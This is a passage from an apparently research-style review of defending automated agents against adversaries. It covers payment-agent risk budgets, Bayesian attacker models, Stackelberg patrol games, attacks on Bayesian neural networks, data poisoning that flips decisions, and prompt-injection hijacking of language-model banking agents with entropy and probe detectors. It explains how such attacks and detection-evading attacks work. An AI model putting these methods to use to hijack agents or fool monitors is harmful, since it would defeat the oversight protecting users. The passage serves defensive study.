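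Their own system plans one step at a time. It hides the untrusted parts of the screen from the planner, which writes a small program for the next action. This program fixes the queries about the hidden parts and how the answers may be used. An isolated model then supplies the answers. For example, a customer's review can determine the text the agent types but not the box it types into. This system completed 53.6% of the tasks, so most of the loss came from planning too far ahead rather than from the separation itself.

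Choudhary and colleagues ran no attacks. They argue that the system is secure, assuming that every piece of attacker-controlled content is labelled "untrusted". *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) explains that labelling is difficult because a screen mixes trusted and untrusted content. An agent would be useless if it distrusted the whole screen and unsafe if it trusted all of it.

### A limit on expected cost

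Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, propose to build limits into the agent's own planning. Their Reflective Risk-Aware Agent Architecture uses a constrained MDP, which is an MDP with costs C as well as rewards R. The agent looks for the policy that achieves

max_π E[Σ_t γᵗ R(s_t, a_t)], subject to E[Σ_t γᵗ C(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d,

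where d is the cost budget. There can be several kinds of cost, each with its own budget. A model of the world predicts the rewards and costs of each possible action, a filter blocks plans that look unsafe, and a reflection module reviews past decisions.

To balance reward against cost, the agent keeps a price λ for risk. At each step it chooses the action with the highest Q_R + λ(d − Q_C), where Q_R and Q_C are the predicted reward and cost. It then updates the price:

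λ ← max(0, λ + η(Q_C − d)).

The price rises when the chosen action costs more than the budget and falls when it costs less. The number η sets how quickly the price changes.

In the payment example, let the cost be the expected loss from forgeries, and treat each instruction separately. At a 2% chance of forgery, paying has a reward of 9.8 and a cost of 2, while verifying has a reward of 6.86 and a cost of 0.06. With d = 1, η = 0.5 and a starting price of zero, the agent pays the first four instructions before the price is high enough to make it verify. It then verifies about half of the later instructions, which keeps the average cost close to 1.

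This is a much weaker guarantee than the 600-dollar cap because the budget limits only the average cost. A single forgery that gets through still costs 100. The agent also needs an estimate of the attacker to calculate the costs. If the true share of forgeries were 10% but the agent still assumed 2%, the average cost would be about 5, five times the budget.

Su and colleagues report no experiments, and nobody appears to have published an implementation or a test of the whole architecture. *DreamGuard* (2026), which resembles one part of the architecture, uses a learned model to predict the risk of an agent's next action, then allows, pauses or blocks that action.

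### Who sets the limits

A Bayesian can reply that someone still has to choose the limits, and that doing so well means judging how likely attacks are and how much they would cost. Suppose 5% of instructions are genuine requests for between 200 and 300 dollars, and each one the agent cannot pay costs 20 dollars in staff time. Raising the limit from 200 to 300 dollars saves an average of 1 dollar per instruction, but lets every successful forger take another 100 dollars. The higher limit is worthwhile only if successful forgeries make up less than 1% of instructions.

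The proposals for limits contain many such judgements. Du and colleagues suggest choosing between the 95th and the 99th percentile by weighing interruptions against the agent's freedom to act. They also calculated their thresholds from runs they knew were free of attacks, whereas a company using its own logs would have to judge which runs were clean. Tallam and Miller would let an agent read a calendar after a basic check but require extra approval for a wire transfer, which amounts to ranking actions by their possible loss. David C advises organisations not to use a language model at all if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, which they would first have to estimate.

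Supporters of limits can accept all this and still prefer them, because a designer can set a limit before the task begins, when the attacker's message has no influence. An agent that judges every message exposes its judgement to the attacker each time. A rough estimate may also be good enough for setting the limit. When Du and colleagues moved the thresholds from the 80th percentile to the highest value in past runs, attack success changed by at most 0.4 percentage points in either of the two settings they tested.

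An agent can also use both approaches, using a cap to reduce the damage if its estimate is wrong and the estimate to decide when to call the supplier.

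## Can an agent's model of its attacker be accurate enough?

Even with its losses capped, the payment agent needs an estimate of the attacker to decide when to verify. The estimate only has to fall in the right range, which is 3% to 70% for verifying. Critics of attacker models doubt that a defender can estimate even this accurately against an opponent who hides, reacts and lies.

### Where the numbers come from

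A bank can use thousands of past loans to estimate how often borrowers default, but few defenders have such records of attacks. *Insider threat modeling* reports that little data exists on attacks by employees, partly because many organisations disclose them only when the law requires it.

Defenders therefore rely on judgement. Banks and colleagues consider the probability of each attack the hardest input to obtain. Risk analysts have established ways to estimate the effects of an attack, and defenders can examine their own values, but nobody can interview the attacker. Experts have to answer on the attacker's behalf, and they may all share the same misconception.

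### Predicting an opponent who is predicting you

When the attacker can't see the defence, its choice depends on what it expects the defender to do, which depends on what it thinks the defender expects, and so on. For the forger in the earlier example, forging is worth 10 if the agent pays at once and −17.5 if the agent verifies, so the forger goes ahead only if it thinks the chance of verification is below about 36%.

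An agent that expects forged instructions will verify them, so a forger who foresees this gives up. If the agent foresees that, it pays without verifying, and a forger who anticipates this sends the fake invoice after all. The agent's best action therefore depends on where this reasoning stops. Game theory ends the regress with an equilibrium, in which the agent verifies 36% of the time and 3% of instructions are forged, but only if each side knows the other's payoffs.

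An ARA analyst instead stops at a chosen depth, and each further level requires more judgements. At the first level, the analyst needs three distributions: the attacker's values, its estimates of success, and its forecast of what the defender will do. At the second level, the analyst derives that forecast, rather than assessing it directly, from three distributions describing what the attacker believes about the defender, which brings the total to five. A third level brings it to seven.

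Banks and colleagues cite studies in which people rarely reasoned beyond the second level, except in highly structured games such as chess. An analyst facing a human opponent therefore has good reason to model only the first few levels, but still doesn't know which of them a particular attacker uses. The experiments with simple games showed that overestimating an attacker's depth of reasoning can be as harmful as underestimating it.

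### When the true attacker is not on the list

Defenders can also be wrong about what kind of attacker they face. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of Petya, a program that locks files until the victim pays, so many organisations responded as they would to ordinary ransomware. But NotPetya's makers had designed it to destroy data, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

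More evidence may not correct such a mistake. In the earlier example, the payment agent considers the purchasing assistant either loyal (naming a new account in 5% of its requests, all genuine) or hijacked (naming one in 50%, all fraudulent). If an attacker has hijacked the assistant but uses new accounts in only 15% of requests, the assistant matches neither type on the agent's list.

Each request with a new account multiplies the odds of hijacking by 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each ordinary request multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. In 20 requests, three of them with new accounts, the odds change by a factor of

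10³ × 0.53¹⁷ ≈ 0.02.

The probability of hijacking therefore falls from 2% to about 0.04%. After 40 requests, six of which name new accounts, it falls to about 0.0007%. The agent becomes almost certain that the assistant is loyal, even though the assistant names new accounts three times as often as a loyal one would. Any attacker who keeps the share of new accounts below about 22% will look loyal in the long run.

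By the twentieth request, even another new account would raise the probability only to about 0.4%, far below the 3% at which verifying becomes worthwhile. The agent therefore pays, and loses an average of 6.5 per request. Verifying every request would earn it 5.5. (As before, these figures leave out what the agent would learn when an unpaid supplier complained.)

Adding the missing type would help. If the agent had initially given a 0.1% probability to a hijacker who uses new accounts 15% of the time, that probability would rise to about 53% after 100 requests, 15 of which used new accounts. But Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a type that starts at zero, so the designer has to think of the patient hijacker in advance.

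### Attackers who imitate another type

A complete list of attacker types does not help if the attacker can pretend to be another type. Researchers have studied this problem in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after seeing it. In a security game, the leader is usually a defender who assigns guards at random with chosen probabilities. The attacker learns these probabilities but not where the guards will be on a given day.

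To choose the probabilities well, the defender needs to know how much the attacker values each target. It can learn this by trying different schedules and watching where the attacker strikes. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) assumes, as is usual in this research, that followers (here, the attackers) pursue their immediate interest and ignore later rounds, but a patient attacker would not.

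*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows what such an attacker can gain. In its example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from a failed attack.

| Attacker's behaviour | Guard's time at A and B | Attacker's average gain | Defender's average loss |
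|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% and 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Pretends to value both equally | 50% and 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

An attacker that behaves honestly gains 0.75 on average from either target. If it instead pretends to value A no more than B, the defender guards A less, and the attacker then attacks A.

Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker free to imitate any type can always do best by leading the defender to play its own maximin strategy. The defender could have calculated that strategy without observing the attacker, so it gains nothing by learning. The proof leaves out gains and losses during the learning period and assumes that the attacker keeps imitating the same type afterwards.

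Deception also works in other settings. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies which preferences a follower should fake to gain the most in Stackelberg games generally. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the learner is the follower. The leader first rewards one of the learner's actions to give it a good record, then changes its own behaviour so that the action no longer serves the learner. The paper proves that the leader gains from this in a certain class of games, but not in all.

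A defender can reduce an attacker's gain from deception by deciding in advance how it will use what it learns. In Gan and colleagues' example, the defender could guard B 49% of the time instead of 50% whenever the attacker appears to value both targets equally. An attacker keeping up that pretence would then have to strike B, where it gains only about 0.5, compared with 0.75 if it is honest.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to two equally likely types of poacher. With the remedy, the defender loses only 0.005 against the type worth imitating and averages 0.2475 over both types, compared with 0 from the best single patrol schedule for both. However, in large games even an approximately optimal remedy can be too hard to compute.

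Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* that pessimism about learning comes from an unusual case, that of a seller setting prices. If the seller raises the price for customers who buy readily, a patient customer will hold back at first. Economists have shown that no policy of changing prices then earns the seller more than the best fixed price. But Albert and colleagues prove that in randomly generated Stackelberg games, the chance that a leader can profit from learning approaches 100% as the number of follower types grows, even when the follower is fully strategic.

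Their leader must know the probabilities of the types and commit in advance to how it will respond to each history. A security agency may be unable to make this commitment credible. The result concerns the leader's average outcome, and Albert and colleagues note that learning generally does not help a leader who wants the best worst-case outcome. Whether deception defeats learning therefore depends partly on the defender's objective.

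Limits on the attacker's ability to deceive also help. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a follower who knows how the leader learns but has a limited budget for distorting the evidence. When the follower is approximately rational, a simple learning rule keeps the leader's losses growing at the slowest achievable rate. In one example, the manipulation even helps the leader by partly correcting a bias in its estimates.

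### Breaking the forecast into smaller judgements

Supporters of attacker models propose using expert judgement to make up for the shortage of data. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues suggest that, instead of estimating the probability of an attack directly, experts answer several easier questions, such as what an attack costs the attacker, what a success is worth, and how likely the attacker thinks success is. ARA then combines their answers in a simulation.

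If an attack costs c and a success brings b, an attacker who cares only about average profit attacks when its estimated chance of success exceeds c/b. The forger who spends 20 to gain 50 needs a chance above 40%. In one example from the paper, the expert's distribution for this minimum chance has an average of about 33%. The expert also thinks the attacker's estimate of success lies between 50% and 100% without a defence and between 10% and 40% with one, with all values in each range equally likely. The simulation gives attack probabilities of 92% without the defence and 43% with it. Colleagues can dispute each of the expert's three judgements separately, which they could not do if the expert had only given the estimate of 92%.

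Other research supports breaking forecasts into parts in general, but the evidence for this particular method is weak. Ríos Insua and colleagues report a variance of about 0.056 for direct estimates and 0.00002 for ARA. The first figure describes a hypothetical expert whose answer could be almost anything. The second comes from running the same simulation repeatedly with the same inputs, using 10,000 samples each time. Random sampling alone would produce a variance of (2/3 × 1/3)/10,000, or about 0.00002. The ARA figure therefore measures only the simulation's precision, and the comparison doesn't show whether experts judge attackers better this way. Ríos Insua and colleagues planned to test that in experiments with people.

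A designer can also use sensitivity analysis to check whether errors in the judgements would matter, varying the inputs to look for the point at which the best decision changes. In another example from the same paper, a user must connect to a website by either a safe route that costs €150,000 or a risky route that is free. A security key for the risky route costs €50,000. In the simulation, the chance of an attack on the risky route is 66% without the key and 23% with it, and the user's best choice is to buy the key.

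We can calculate from the published utilities that, with the other forecast unchanged, the key remains the best choice unless the chance of an attack is above 79% with the key or below 17% without it. The experts can therefore be badly wrong without misleading the user. But this analysis covers only errors in quantities that the model contains. If attackers can steal the key and the model omits that possibility, varying the existing numbers will not reveal the danger.

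### Learning with conjectures that may all be wrong

Hammar and colleagues ask what a defender can still achieve if its model leaves out the truth. Their example is a computer network under a long-running attack. At each step, the attacker can try to take over another server, and the defender can restore compromised ones. Restoring them interrupts service to customers. The defender sees only security alerts, many of them caused by ordinary customers, while the attacker sees everything.

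The defender keeps probabilities over several conjectures, such as how likely an attack is to succeed or how many steps ahead the attacker plans. At each step, it does the following:

1. It updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the latest alerts.
2. It draws a conjecture at random according to these probabilities.
3. It works out what the attacker would do if the conjecture were true.
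4. It plans a few steps ahead on that basis and takes the first action of the plan.

Hammar and colleagues prove that the probabilities concentrate on the conjectures that best fit the observations, even if none is true. The best fit is the one with the lowest relative entropy D(p‖q), where p is the true distribution of the observations and q is the distribution the conjecture predicts. The theorem requires every possible observation to have a positive probability under some conjecture. For conjectures about the network, it also requires the network to stay the same.

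The same measure explains the agent's mistake about the purchasing assistant. When the assistant names new accounts 15% of the time, the relative entropy is about 0.07 for "loyal" and 0.27 for "hijacked", so the agent settles on "loyal". The best-fitting conjecture can therefore lead to the worst decisions, because relative entropy doesn't measure how much harm each mistake would do.

The experiments used data from a virtual copy of a network with 64 servers. In one simulation, the defender had to find out whether the attacker planned one or two steps ahead, and its belief settled on the right answer after five steps. As the theory suggests, beliefs also settled when the defender's list of possibilities left out the true chance of a successful attack. In the simulations with a wrong conjecture, the defender's losses rose with the size of the error.

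A longer list of conjectures is more likely to include the truth, but it slows the method down. The method took about 7 minutes to converge with two possible planning depths for the attacker and about 137 minutes with eight.

Hammar and colleagues also compared their method with SNORT, an established intrusion detection and prevention system, on the virtual network. They tested SNORT with two rules, one blocking traffic that caused high-priority alerts and the other blocking traffic that caused medium-priority alerts. The first blocked few customers, and the second blocked more of the attacker's traffic. The new method did about as well as the better rule on each measure, and adapted when the pattern of alerts changed halfway through. However, the defender's list contained both patterns, and the attacker attacked at every step whatever the defender did. The test shows that the method can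 switch between known possibilities, but not how it copes with an unforeseen or deceptive attacker.

### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Security planners have used uncertain attacker models for almost two decades. Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a scheduling program developed at the University of Southern California, in August 2007. Pita, Jain and colleagues explain in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that the police cannot cover the whole airport all the time, and that attackers can watch for patterns and exploit them. To address this, ARMOR chooses when to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to patrol with dogs.

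The police face adversaries with different aims, as USC Viterbi's *Viterbi Software on the Anti-Terror Beat at LAX* (2007) explains. ARMOR represents them as types in a Bayesian Stackelberg game and looks for the schedule x that achieves

max_x Σ_θ μ(θ) U(x, j_θ(x)).

Here μ(θ) is the probability of type θ, j_θ(x) is the target that this type would choose after studying the schedule, and U is the resulting value to the police. The solution is a set of probabilities from which the program draws each day's assignments. According to *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, officers can adjust or override the result. Airport security experts supplied the inputs, so an attacker could not distort them by imitating another type, but the experts could still be wrong.

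The university that had developed ARMOR analysed a six-month pilot and announced that the system worked (Gribben, 2008). A research centre at the university had funded the work. Later evaluations judged ARMOR better than both schedules made by hand and choosing every option equally often.

These comparisons can show that schedules became less predictable, or that they would do better against the attackers in the model, but not that real attackers resemble the model. If a serious attack on the airport would otherwise happen once in 20 years, the chance of six months without one would be about 97.5% under any schedule. Even a longer period without an attack would not show whether ARMOR had deterred an attacker, sent one to another airport, or faced none at all.

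### Poaching patrols in Uganda and Cambodia

Poaching is common enough to provide a better test. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) predicts where rangers will find snares and other signs of poaching, then plans patrols. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes earlier tests in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. In one eight-month test, rangers visited 27 areas that the model had rated as high or low threat.

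In *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019), Xu, Gholami and colleagues improved the model and tested it in two more places. They divided each park into one-kilometre squares. The model uses each square's terrain, roads, villages, wildlife and earlier patrols to estimate the chance that rangers will detect poaching there. It learns from past records how poachers behave and does not assume that poachers calculate perfectly. Rangers miss well-hidden snares, so a square without a recorded snare may still contain one. The model therefore gives less weight to short patrols that found nothing.

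The planner also uses the model's uncertainty. If g is the predicted chance of finding poaching in a square and ν is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, the square is worth

g − βgν,

where β sets how strongly the planner avoids uncertain predictions. With g = 0.4, ν = 0.5 and β = 1, the value falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Xu and colleagues report that planning this way increases detection by an average of 30%. They calculated this gain by scoring both sets of patrols with the formula that includes the penalty for uncertainty, so it is not a count of additional snares found by rangers.

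The field tests covered areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, each classed as high, medium or low risk. The rangers did not know the classes. The table gives the share of patrolled squares where rangers found poaching.

| Place and period | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Uganda, Nov–Dec 2017 | 33% | 24% | 20% |
| Murchison Falls, Uganda, Jan–Mar 2018 | 47% | 21% | 8% |
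| Srepok, Cambodia, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 33% | 13% | 0% |
| Srepok, Cambodia, Feb–Mar 2019 | 32% | 8% | 0% |

The order was right in all four periods, but the Ugandan results are weaker evidence for the model than they seem. Rangers there walked further in each high-risk square, about 4.0 kilometres compared with 1.3 in low-risk squares in the first period, and longer patrols find more snares. Per kilometre walked in that period, they found poaching in fewer squares in the high-risk areas than in the others. This measure somewhat understates the model's accuracy, because a square counts only once however far rangers walk in it. In Cambodia, patrols in the first period covered similar distances per square in all three classes, so the difference in how often they found poaching is much better evidence that the model works.

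The rangers' extra effort in Uganda also suggests that they already knew which areas were dangerous. The tests did not compare the model's forecasts with the rangers' own, so it is unclear how much the model added to what the rangers already knew.

In the first month in Cambodia, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with the usual 200 or 300. This comparison had no control group, and the number of rangers had more than doubled between 2016 and 2018. Xu and colleagues warn that changes in staffing and in the illegal market make such comparisons unreliable.

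These tests show that a model fitted to past behaviour can predict where poachers will set snares over the next few months, but they do not show how poachers respond to the new patrols. Removing a snare may save an animal, but the poacher may set another elsewhere. The model includes earlier patrols partly to account for deterrence, but the tests did not vary the patrols at random to measure that effect. A poaching forecast that was accurate under the old patrol routes could therefore fail once rangers began to follow it.

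### Scoring forecasts against real attacks

To settle the question, researchers would have to record forecasts of real attacks in advance and score them against what attackers did. One common measure is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the attack happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and an attacker model would need to score lower than simpler forecasts, such as the past rate of attacks or an expert's direct estimate.

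The forecasts should also cover more than one defence, because the agent needs to know how attackers would respond to each. In the payment example, the simulation predicted that forgeries would make up 10% of instructions if the agent paid at once and 2% if it verified. Researchers could randomly assign many companies to one policy or the other, make the policies visible to outsiders, and count the forgeries. Among the companies that paid at once, the forecast of 10% would score better than a fixed forecast of 2% if forgeries made up more than 6% of instructions. The difference between the groups would show how much verification discouraged forgers, and a rise in forgeries at companies outside the trial would suggest that some forgers had switched targets.

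Ríos Insua and colleagues note in their work on expert judgement that nearly 30% of the questions in one forecasting study involved adversaries, including whether Syria would use chemical or biological weapons by a certain date. Fraud and poaching are frequent enough that a trial could produce useful scores for forecasts of them within months, but scoring forecasts of terrorist attacks would require many sites and many years.

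## Do these defences survive an attacker who knows them?

A forecast that was accurate in the past can fail once attackers learn how the agent uses it. Some researchers hoped that an agent that tracks its own uncertainty would still be safe, because a manipulated input should look unfamiliar and make the agent unsure. They have tested this idea most thoroughly on image classifiers.

### Why averaging over many networks might help

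An ordinary neural network has one setting of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over many settings and averages their predictions. The usual attack on an image classifier uses the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the error.

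Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, proved that in an idealised limit the gradient averaged over networks is zero, so the attacker has no direction to follow. Real images are a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations. A network that fits this part perfectly has no error anywhere along it, so any remaining gradient must point away from real images. The training data contain no information about what the network should do in those directions. Each perfectly fitted network therefore has a counterpart with the opposite gradient, and the two cancel in the average.

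For example, suppose an input consists of two numbers that are always equal in real data, and the right answer is their common value. The formulas (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 5(x₁ − x₂) and (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 5(x₁ − x₂) both fit the real data perfectly. If an attacker raises x₁ by 0.1 and lowers x₂ by 0.1, the first formula's answer rises by 1 and the second's falls by 1, but the average of the two answers stays the same.

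The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The network is infinitely wide, and its weights have independent normal priors.
- Real data lie on a flat surface (a linear subspace) within the space of possible inputs.
- The network averages over the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for large networks.
- The network has almost no error on real data. Otherwise the attacker can still use the gradient along the surface.
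- The attacker uses gradients.

Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately when the surface is curved. In a small test with two inputs, the average gradient pointing away from the data was 0.013 for a Bayesian network with 512 hidden units and 0.123 for an ordinary one.

### Attacking Bayesian networks

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested whether real Bayesian networks have this protection, using four methods of approximating the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate, draws samples whose distribution approaches the exact posterior, but is practical only for small networks. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network. The other two are forms of variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, one over the network's weights and the other over the functions it computes.

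The attacker knew the whole network and could draw samples from its posterior. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), before and after a 40-step gradient attack. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Method | Digits, clean | Digits, attacked | Clothing, clean | Clothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
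| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Variational, over weights | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Variational, over functions | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

The second task was to detect attacked images by the network's uncertainty. Half of the test images were attacked, and the network set aside the images with the highest uncertainty. Feng and colleagues averaged its accuracy on the rest over all possible cut-offs. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst one 12.5%. Against an attack that first changed the label and then lowered the uncertainty, the three methods that need less computation scored between 18% and 27% on digits. Their uncertainty was lower for the attacked images than for the clean ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60% on digits but only 41% on clothing.

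The third task was to detect images unlike the training data, such as clothing shown to a network trained on digits. Small changes to the clothing images made the networks reject the digits instead. Scores on the same scale fell from about 84% to between 15% and 47%.

Feng and colleagues also examined the code behind earlier claims of robustness and found mistakes that had weakened the attacks. Several studies had applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, twice. The second application turns probabilities of 99% and 1% into 73% and 27%, which weakens the signal the attack needs. One study attacked a single randomly drawn network instead of the average. In another, very large scores caused numerical errors that set many gradients to zero. Correcting the mistakes reduced the reported accuracy under attack from 97% to 2.2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and from 93.8%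 to 0.07% for variational inference.

### Why the proof and the attacks are compatible

Feng and colleagues do not dispute the proof. Their networks were finite and their posteriors approximate, so the gradients were small but not zero. Bortolussi and colleagues themselves point out that a small gradient is enough for attacks that use only its sign. The theorem also describes the gradient only at real images. If a network's score for the right label were 1 − d² at distance d from a real image, the gradient at the image would be zero, but the score would drop below one half at a distance of about 0.71.

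The experiments are harder to reconcile. The current version of Bortolussi and colleagues' paper uses attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a third of the limit Feng and colleagues used for digits. A 15-step attack failed on 86% of digits against a Bayesian network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, compared with 33% against an ordinary network. But Feng and colleagues also tried smaller changes and found no significant advantage for Bayesian networks. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because mistakes in an attack make a defence look better.

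Feng and colleagues recommend checking the attack as well as the defence. Researchers should confirm that the gradients have not vanished, and should increase the permitted change to the input to see whether the network eventually fails. If it never does, the attack is probably faulty. They should also attack every quantity the defence relies on, including its uncertainty estimates.

Later work has partly followed this advice. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) includes Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack in its tests and adds a model of the attacker to the network's training. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout rose sharply when three standard attacks altered pictures of faces, and recommends using that uncertainty as a warning signal. Those attacks normally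 try only to change the predicted label, so the result does not show that the signal would work against an attacker who also tries to lower the uncertainty.

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tests a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The defence measures a response that reveals attacked images. Accuracy under attack fell from 39.6% when the attacker ignored this response to 27.2% when the attacker also tried to suppress it. The defence was still useful, since accuracy without it was 0.3%. When the attacker put ten times as much weight on avoiding detection, accuracy rose to 34.7%, because the attack became worse at changing the label.

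### Distorting the posterior

An attacker can also leave the current input alone and change the records from which the agent learns. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, studied an attacker who can only delete or repeat genuine records. The posterior for an unknown quantity θ becomes

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × Π_i p(x_i | θ)^w_i.

The exponent w_i is 0 if the attacker deletes record i, 1 if they leave it unchanged and 2 if they duplicate it. Papamarkou and colleagues' controller uses the same kind of exponent to discount unreliable sources, but here the attacker sets it.

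Decisions close to a threshold are the easiest for an attacker to reverse. Suppose the payment agent estimates the forgery rate directly from 500 past instructions, 16 of them forged. The rate is 3.2%, so the agent verifies. If an attacker deletes two of the forgeries from the records, the estimate falls to 2.8% and the agent pays without verifying. If 50 of the instructions had been forged, the attacker would have to delete 37 to get the same result.

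Carreau and colleagues showed that such small changes can matter in real data. A trial in Mexico randomly offered small loans to some of 16,560 businesses. The original data suggested that the loans did not raise profits, with an estimated effect of −4.71 and a 95% credible interval that just included zero. After the attacker deleted or repeated a total of 20 records, the estimate rose to 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who had decided against expanding the programme might now expand it.

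Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, attacked a decision directly. A regulator uses radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs work costing 2,000 dollars. With the full data, the expected health cost of doing nothing was about 2,188, so the regulator should order the work. Deleting seven homes from the data, all in other counties, lowered the estimate to 1,976 and reversed the decision. Homes elsewhere affected the Lake County estimate because the model shares information between counties, which normally improves estimates where data are scarce. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the original decision was close.

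An attacker can also target an agent's uncertainty. In a simulated example, the attacker increased the variance of one estimate more than tenfold while barely changing its mean. An agent that becomes more cautious when it is unsure could then refuse useful actions. Such an attack might stop the payment agent from making payments, even if the attacker sent no forgeries.

Both papers assume that the attacker knows the data and the statistical model, including the prior. An attacker who targets a decision must also know the agent's utilities. But Carreau and colleagues found that attacks designed for two different priors changed similar records, so a rough guess at the prior may be enough when data are plentiful. Both papers also assume that the agent does not suspect tampering. They show that ordinary Bayesian updating is vulnerable, but they do not test an agent that models an attacker who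 deletes records, as one using adversarial risk analysis (ARA) would. A defender can use the same attack calculations to find how few missing records would change a decision.

### Denying the agent information

An agent that knows the attacker's method can sometimes undo the damage. For example, if an attacker always swaps two labels, the agent can swap them back. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) proved in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* that the agent cannot undo the damage when the attacker randomises enough.

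In their model, the true environment X is one of N possibilities, and the agent knows the probability of each. During training the attacker shows the agent an environment Y, which may be false. The agent knows how likely the attacker is to show each Y for each X, but not which choice the attacker made this time. Their theorem limits how well any agent can do:

regret ≥ ε × P_e, where H(P_e) + P_e log₂ N ≥ H(X) − I(X; Y).

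Here regret is the value the agent loses by not knowing X, and P_e is the chance that the best possible guess about X is wrong. H measures uncertainty in bits, and I(X; Y) is the number of bits that Y reveals about X. The theorem assumes that each environment has a different best policy and that any other policy loses more than ε. The inequality comes from rate-distortion theory and related work in information theory on how accurately one can recover a message from limited information.

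Suppose forgeries make up either 1% or 20% of instructions, with equal probability, and the agent must choose one policy after training. An agent that knows the rate pays at once when it is 1%, averaging 8.9 per instruction, and verifies when it is 20%, averaging 5. Its overall average is 6.95. If the attacker chooses the training records by tossing a coin, the agent learns nothing about the rate from them. Its best policy is then to verify at either rate, which averages 5.95 per instruction, 1 less than if it knew the rate.

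The theorem gives almost exactly this answer. The smallest loss from a wrong policy is 2, and a guess is wrong half the time, so regret is at least about 2 × 0.5 = 1. The inequality for P_e alone would give a weaker bound of about 0.45, because it guarantees only that the error rate is at least 23%. The attack does limited harm here because verifying works reasonably well in both environments. But in one of Lu and colleagues' examples, with three states and three actions, the agent lost 44.3% of the value it could have had.

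No method of inference can recover information missing from the observations. But the theorem assumes that the attacker controls what the agent learns and that the agent then keeps its policy. An agent that keeps learning from a source beyond the attacker's control, such as phone calls to suppliers, can still find out the truth. Some of Lu and colleagues' other experiments tested agents that used the misleading policies they had learned, instead of the best response to a known attack, so those results are weaker evidence about an agent that expects to be deceived.

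### Uncertainty inside hijacked language-model agents

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* that uncertainty can still reveal an attack. They tested nine open language models as banking agents in 576 scenarios, using four kinds of prompt injection. Between 82% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. They then tried six common defences, such as warnings in the prompt and a second model acting as a judge. For two of the three models with detailed published results, every defence left the agent slightly more vulnerable. These are small models, and current agents may do much better. Du and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 resisted almost every attack in the benchmark that these banking tasks came from.

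The hijacked agents usually obeyed at the first opportunity and seldom expressed doubt, but their word choices were less certain than in normal runs. Zhu and colleagues measured this uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and about 0.69 when it splits the probability equally between two tokens.

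They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity just after it received a tool's output. When set to raise false alarms in 5% of normal runs, the probe caught between 86% and 100% of hijacks. They did not report how many attacks an entropy threshold would catch. If 2% of runs are hijacked and the probe catches 97% of them, an alarm raises the probability of a hijack to about 28%. In the payment example, that is a good reason to verify the instruction but not to ignore it.

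The probe may be recognising the planted text rather than the hijack. Every attack on three of the models succeeded, so the normal runs used for comparison must have contained no injection. If so, an attacker might escape detection by wording the instruction differently. Zhu and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to keep entropy low or fool the probe. The results for image classifiers are a reason to run that test before relying on either signal.

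### Worst-case training has the same weakness

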